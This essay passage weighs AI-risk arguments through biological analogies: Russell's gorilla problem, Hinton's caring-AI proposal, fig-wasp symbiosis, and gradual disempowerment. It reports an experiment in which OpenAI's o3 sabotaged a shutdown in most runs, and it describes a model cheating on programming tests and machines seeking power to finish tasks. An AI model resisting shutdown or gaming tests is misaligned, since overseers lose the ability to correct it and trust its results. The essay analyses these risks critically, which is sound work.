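The clover example also shows a gap in Butler's reasoning. He treats being needed as a form of protection, but clover's need for bees gives the bees no say in what happens to the field, because they can't collectively withhold pollination to bargain. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what they provide. Needing something to survive also doesn't mean being ruled by it, since people would die without wheat and yet wheat doesn't rule them.

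AI already meets part of Butler's condition. Copying a finished model takes very little human work, and AI agents write some of the code for the next one. But supplying chips, power stations and data centres still requires large numbers of people in many countries, who could in principle refuse.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, compares people with gorillas. Millions of years ago, the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only if people let them. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell's definition of the "gorilla problem" as the question of whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he asked American senators how people could "maintain power,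 forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent.
2. Companies are trying to build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
3. If they succeed, those machines could control what happens to people.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, which does nothing to protect them. This answers Kelly well, but it doesn't identify which human abilities gave people the advantage.

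Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from human power over other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". A single uneducated person might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People gained their power over other species by cooperating and by passing on tools and knowledge, so "intelligence" may not be the best name for the cause. But AI systems could also work in groups and use technology, so this is little comfort.

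Human power only partly explains what happened to gorillas. People have harmed them mostly by clearing forests, hunting them for meat and spreading disease, seldom out of a wish to wipe them out. Gorillas have done better where people have decided to protect them. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, helped by guards, vets and tourists who pay $1,500 each to see them in Rwanda. They are still powerless, so their fate depends on what people want from the forest and how much people care about the gorillas.

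People sometimes take more from the comparison with gorillas than it supports. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a disaster as the combination of an AI system at least as capable as the smartest person in every field, a goal that almost nobody shares, and an inability to change that goal or switch the system off. The comparison helps to show why this combination would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence of how likely a machine is to have such a goal or to resist correction.

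Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of how they build AI and what powers they give it. People can test AI systems, reject the dangerous ones and restrict what the rest can do. This is an advantage, but its value depends on how well people can choose an AI's aims and check the result.

### Do machines have drives?

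The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think fears of AI turning against people confuse machines with animals. Evolution gave animals a fear of death and, in many species, a desire for rank, because ancestors with those drives left more offspring, but AI systems have no such ancestors. Pinker says stories of robot rebellion project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun says machines won't have destructive emotions unless people build them in.

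Russell argues that a machine could avoid being switched off without fearing anything. A machine told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so staying on becomes part of the task. It could also try to acquire money or computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. This behaviour would come from planning instead of instinct, which weakens the comparison with animals, but it would still be dangerous.

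In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven when it was told to allow the shutdown.

This fits Russell's account, since finishing the problems was the obvious reason to stay on. But o3 had also learned from a great deal of human writing about staying alive, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it was planning or imitating. One sentence also cut the count from 79 to seven, and nobody can reduce an animal's fear of death that way.

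Training can also miss its target, as it did when a model learned to cheat on programming tests. Evolution is an older example. It favoured people who enjoyed sex because they had more children, but people then invented contraception, which lets them have the enjoyment without the children. Engineers can retrain a model in weeks, but only after they notice that its aims are wrong, and they have no reason to look further if it behaves well in every test.

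### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, looked for a case in which the weaker party does well. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports what he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable AI agent will try to stay switched on and gain control, because both help it to achieve other goals.
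2. People can't expect to dominate such an agent once it is more intelligent than they are.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. The baby succeeds because the mother cares about it, so developers should make AI care about people.

"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He expected most caring machines to want to keep their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

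The third premise is too strong. An adult reed warbler can find food and migrate to Africa, but a newly hatched cuckoo in its nest can make it work all day. The cuckoo pushes the warbler's eggs out and then begs with a call that sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks. Ministers also direct scientists who know far more than they do, although it helps that ministers have legal authority and the scientists are paid to do the work.

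A human baby gets its way because its mother's body and brain respond to its cries, its smell and its face. This response evolved because mothers who had it raised more surviving children, who inherited it. AI has no such evolutionary history, so engineers would have to train it to care for people. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically.

The warbler's care responds to an open beak and a begging call, which usually come from its own young but can come from another bird's chick. An AI model's care could be misdirected in a similar way. If developers rewarded a model for making users say they feel cared for, it might learn to get users to say so instead of looking after them, and it would then flatter people who needed to hear bad news.

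Even genuine maternal care has limits. Mothers in many species abandon or kill some of their young when food is scarce, and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented human mothers doing so in desperate conditions. A baby also controls very little. It can get its mother to feed it and pick it up at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and a good mother refuses many of its demands. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

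Babies also grow up, and a mother's care normally prepares them to manage without her. Hinton's AI would presumably have to look after people for as long as it was more capable than they were. His comparison is therefore better evidence that a stronger party can care for a weaker one than that the weaker one stays in control.

### Partners and parasites

Some writers compare people and machines to species that live closely together, without assuming that either side is in charge. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae feed inside the figs. Licklider hoped people and computers would work together as closely.

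Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and doing calculations. A computer could do that work while he set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers. He counted people and machines as partners only if the human contribution mattered in its own right, rather than merely filling gaps in the automation as it did in the plants that Bainbridge later described.

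The partnership between fig and wasp also needs protection against cheating. A wasp that lays its eggs without pollinating gets food for its young and gives the tree nothing. In several fig species, the tree drops many of its unpollinated figs, and the larvae inside die. Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre reported in 2010 that wasps that failed to pollinate were more common on the species that were least likely to drop these figs. The partnership lasts because the tree limits cheating this way and because neither side has a substitute for the other.

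AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build a substitute for the human partner. Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500. His fig tree analogy describes people who use AI today quite well, but he never presented the partnership as permanent.

In "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" (2025), Rachael Brown and Robert Brooks argue that people's relationship with their phones has become parasitic, meaning that one side gains at the other's expense. Phones began as very useful tools and in many ways still are. But many apps now hold people's attention for the benefit of advertisers and app companies, while users lose sleep and time with friends.

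Brown and Brooks draw their condition for preventing exploitation in a partnership from coral reefs. A small fish called the cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, but prefers to bite off their nutritious mucus. A larger fish that gets bitten can chase the wrasse or go to another cleaner. This works because the larger fish can feel the bite and leave. Phone users often can't tell how an app is exploiting them, and they can't easily leave when their friends, bank and employer all expect them to have a phone. Brown and Brooks want governments to help because individual users can do so little alone.

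The same condition applies to AI. A customer has some of the larger fish's power if she can see that a chatbot is steering her towards an advertiser's product and can take her records to a rival, but much less if the chatbot holds years of private conversations that no other company can read. Unlike a tapeworm, a phone or chatbot gains nothing from exploiting people. The profit goes to the company behind it, which a government can fine, so this kind of exploitation is easier to police.

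The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) ask in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole. Something similar happened well over a billion years ago, when one microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply energy to the cells of animals and plants.

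Shared reproduction keeps such a union from becoming parasitic. A mitochondrion passes from mother to child in the egg, so it leaves no descendants if its host has no children. An influenza virus, by contrast, can thrive even if its host does badly, as long as it spreads first. In 1991 James Bull and colleagues tested this principle on a virus that infects bacteria. The least harmful strains won when the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its offspring, but more harmful strains had the advantage when it could also infect new bacteria.

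At present, AI spreads more like influenza than like mitochondria. Companies copy a model because customers pay for it, and its spread hardly depends on whether those customers live long or have children. A closer union might not be good for people. A human mitochondrion has kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus contains nearly all the other instructions for building it. The mitochondrion is very secure but has almost no independence, and people could end up in the same position in a closer union with AI.

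### States that no longer need their citizens

Butler's professor expected people to lose control through many useful steps, without a battle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious version of this argument about governments, markets and culture. The argument doesn't require any AI system to be hostile or to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the institutions need people's work, money and cooperation, so they tend to do badly if they neglect people altogether. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second reason because every society so far has depended on people.

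A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages will eventually lose money if children leave school unable to read, so even a selfish minister has a reason to pay for schools. If most revenue came from companies that run AI, the same minister might do better to pay for power stations. Voters could still demand schools, but the government would lose less by refusing.

Rulers need the consent of soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

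Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push institutions toward relying on AI even if their leaders had doubts. A company whose directors check every decision could lose to one that lets AI decide, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals. Firms and families may also stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace those skills, which makes it more likely that AI will. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

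Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would shift the problem to the state, because people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. In their milder scenario, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI outbids people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. This is the same scarcity that could undermine Restrepo's argument about wages.

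Kulveit and colleagues use the historical example of the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to consult everyone else. States that needed taxes and soldiers often had to offer education and political rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later.

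The evidence that oil makes countries more authoritarian is mixed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally have this effect. Others have since argued that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, so institutions built before an oil boom may survive it. But Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, so their government continued to depend on them.

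The best general criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI could replace most workers.

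In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. At the time, ChatGPT was less than a year old and couldn't have replaced them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic power would weaken the resistance by shaping politics and culture. Jedlička is right that this gives too little attention to strikes, elections and stubbornness. But the screenwriters won partly because studios still needed scripts. Opposition can change the outcome most easily while institutions still need the people who object, so the dispute is largely about whether people will object early enough.

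### Living well without power

In the milder scenario, people would live much like pets. A well-kept dog has food, medical care and company, though it neither works nor votes. Such pets are a serious objection to the idea that anyone who isn't needed must be in danger. Butler joked that people might be better off domesticated than in their "present wild state".

Owners keep pets out of affection rather than for their usefulness, since most pet dogs guard nothing and most cats catch few mice. People respond warmly to large eyes, round faces and helplessness, probably because human babies have these features, and over thousands of years people have bred dogs that please them. Pets therefore depend on the same kind of care as the baby in Hinton's analogy, and people happen to extend that care to other species.

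Affection protects only some animals. People eat pigs, which are about as intelligent as dogs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's possible future with that of cattle on an industrial farm, where keepers also feed and house the animals. Affection doesn't always benefit the animal either. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe as a result. Owners also decide, often kindly but without the pet having any say, whether it may have young and when a vet should end its life.

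A pet can also lose its security for reasons that have nothing to do with the pet. The historian Hilda Kean estimates that Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed in the first week of the Second World War. No bombs had fallen on the city, food rationing was months away and the government hadn't ordered the killing. Owners expected hard times, and many thought they were being merciful.

In ordinary times, the law helps pets because a cruel owner can face inspectors, a court and disapproving neighbours. These are other humans, who are just as powerful as the owner and mostly agree that cruelty to dogs is wrong. People who depended on a more capable AI would need something similar, such as other AI systems able to stop it and reliably willing to do so. They would still be relying on the good will of their protectors unless they kept some way to replace them.
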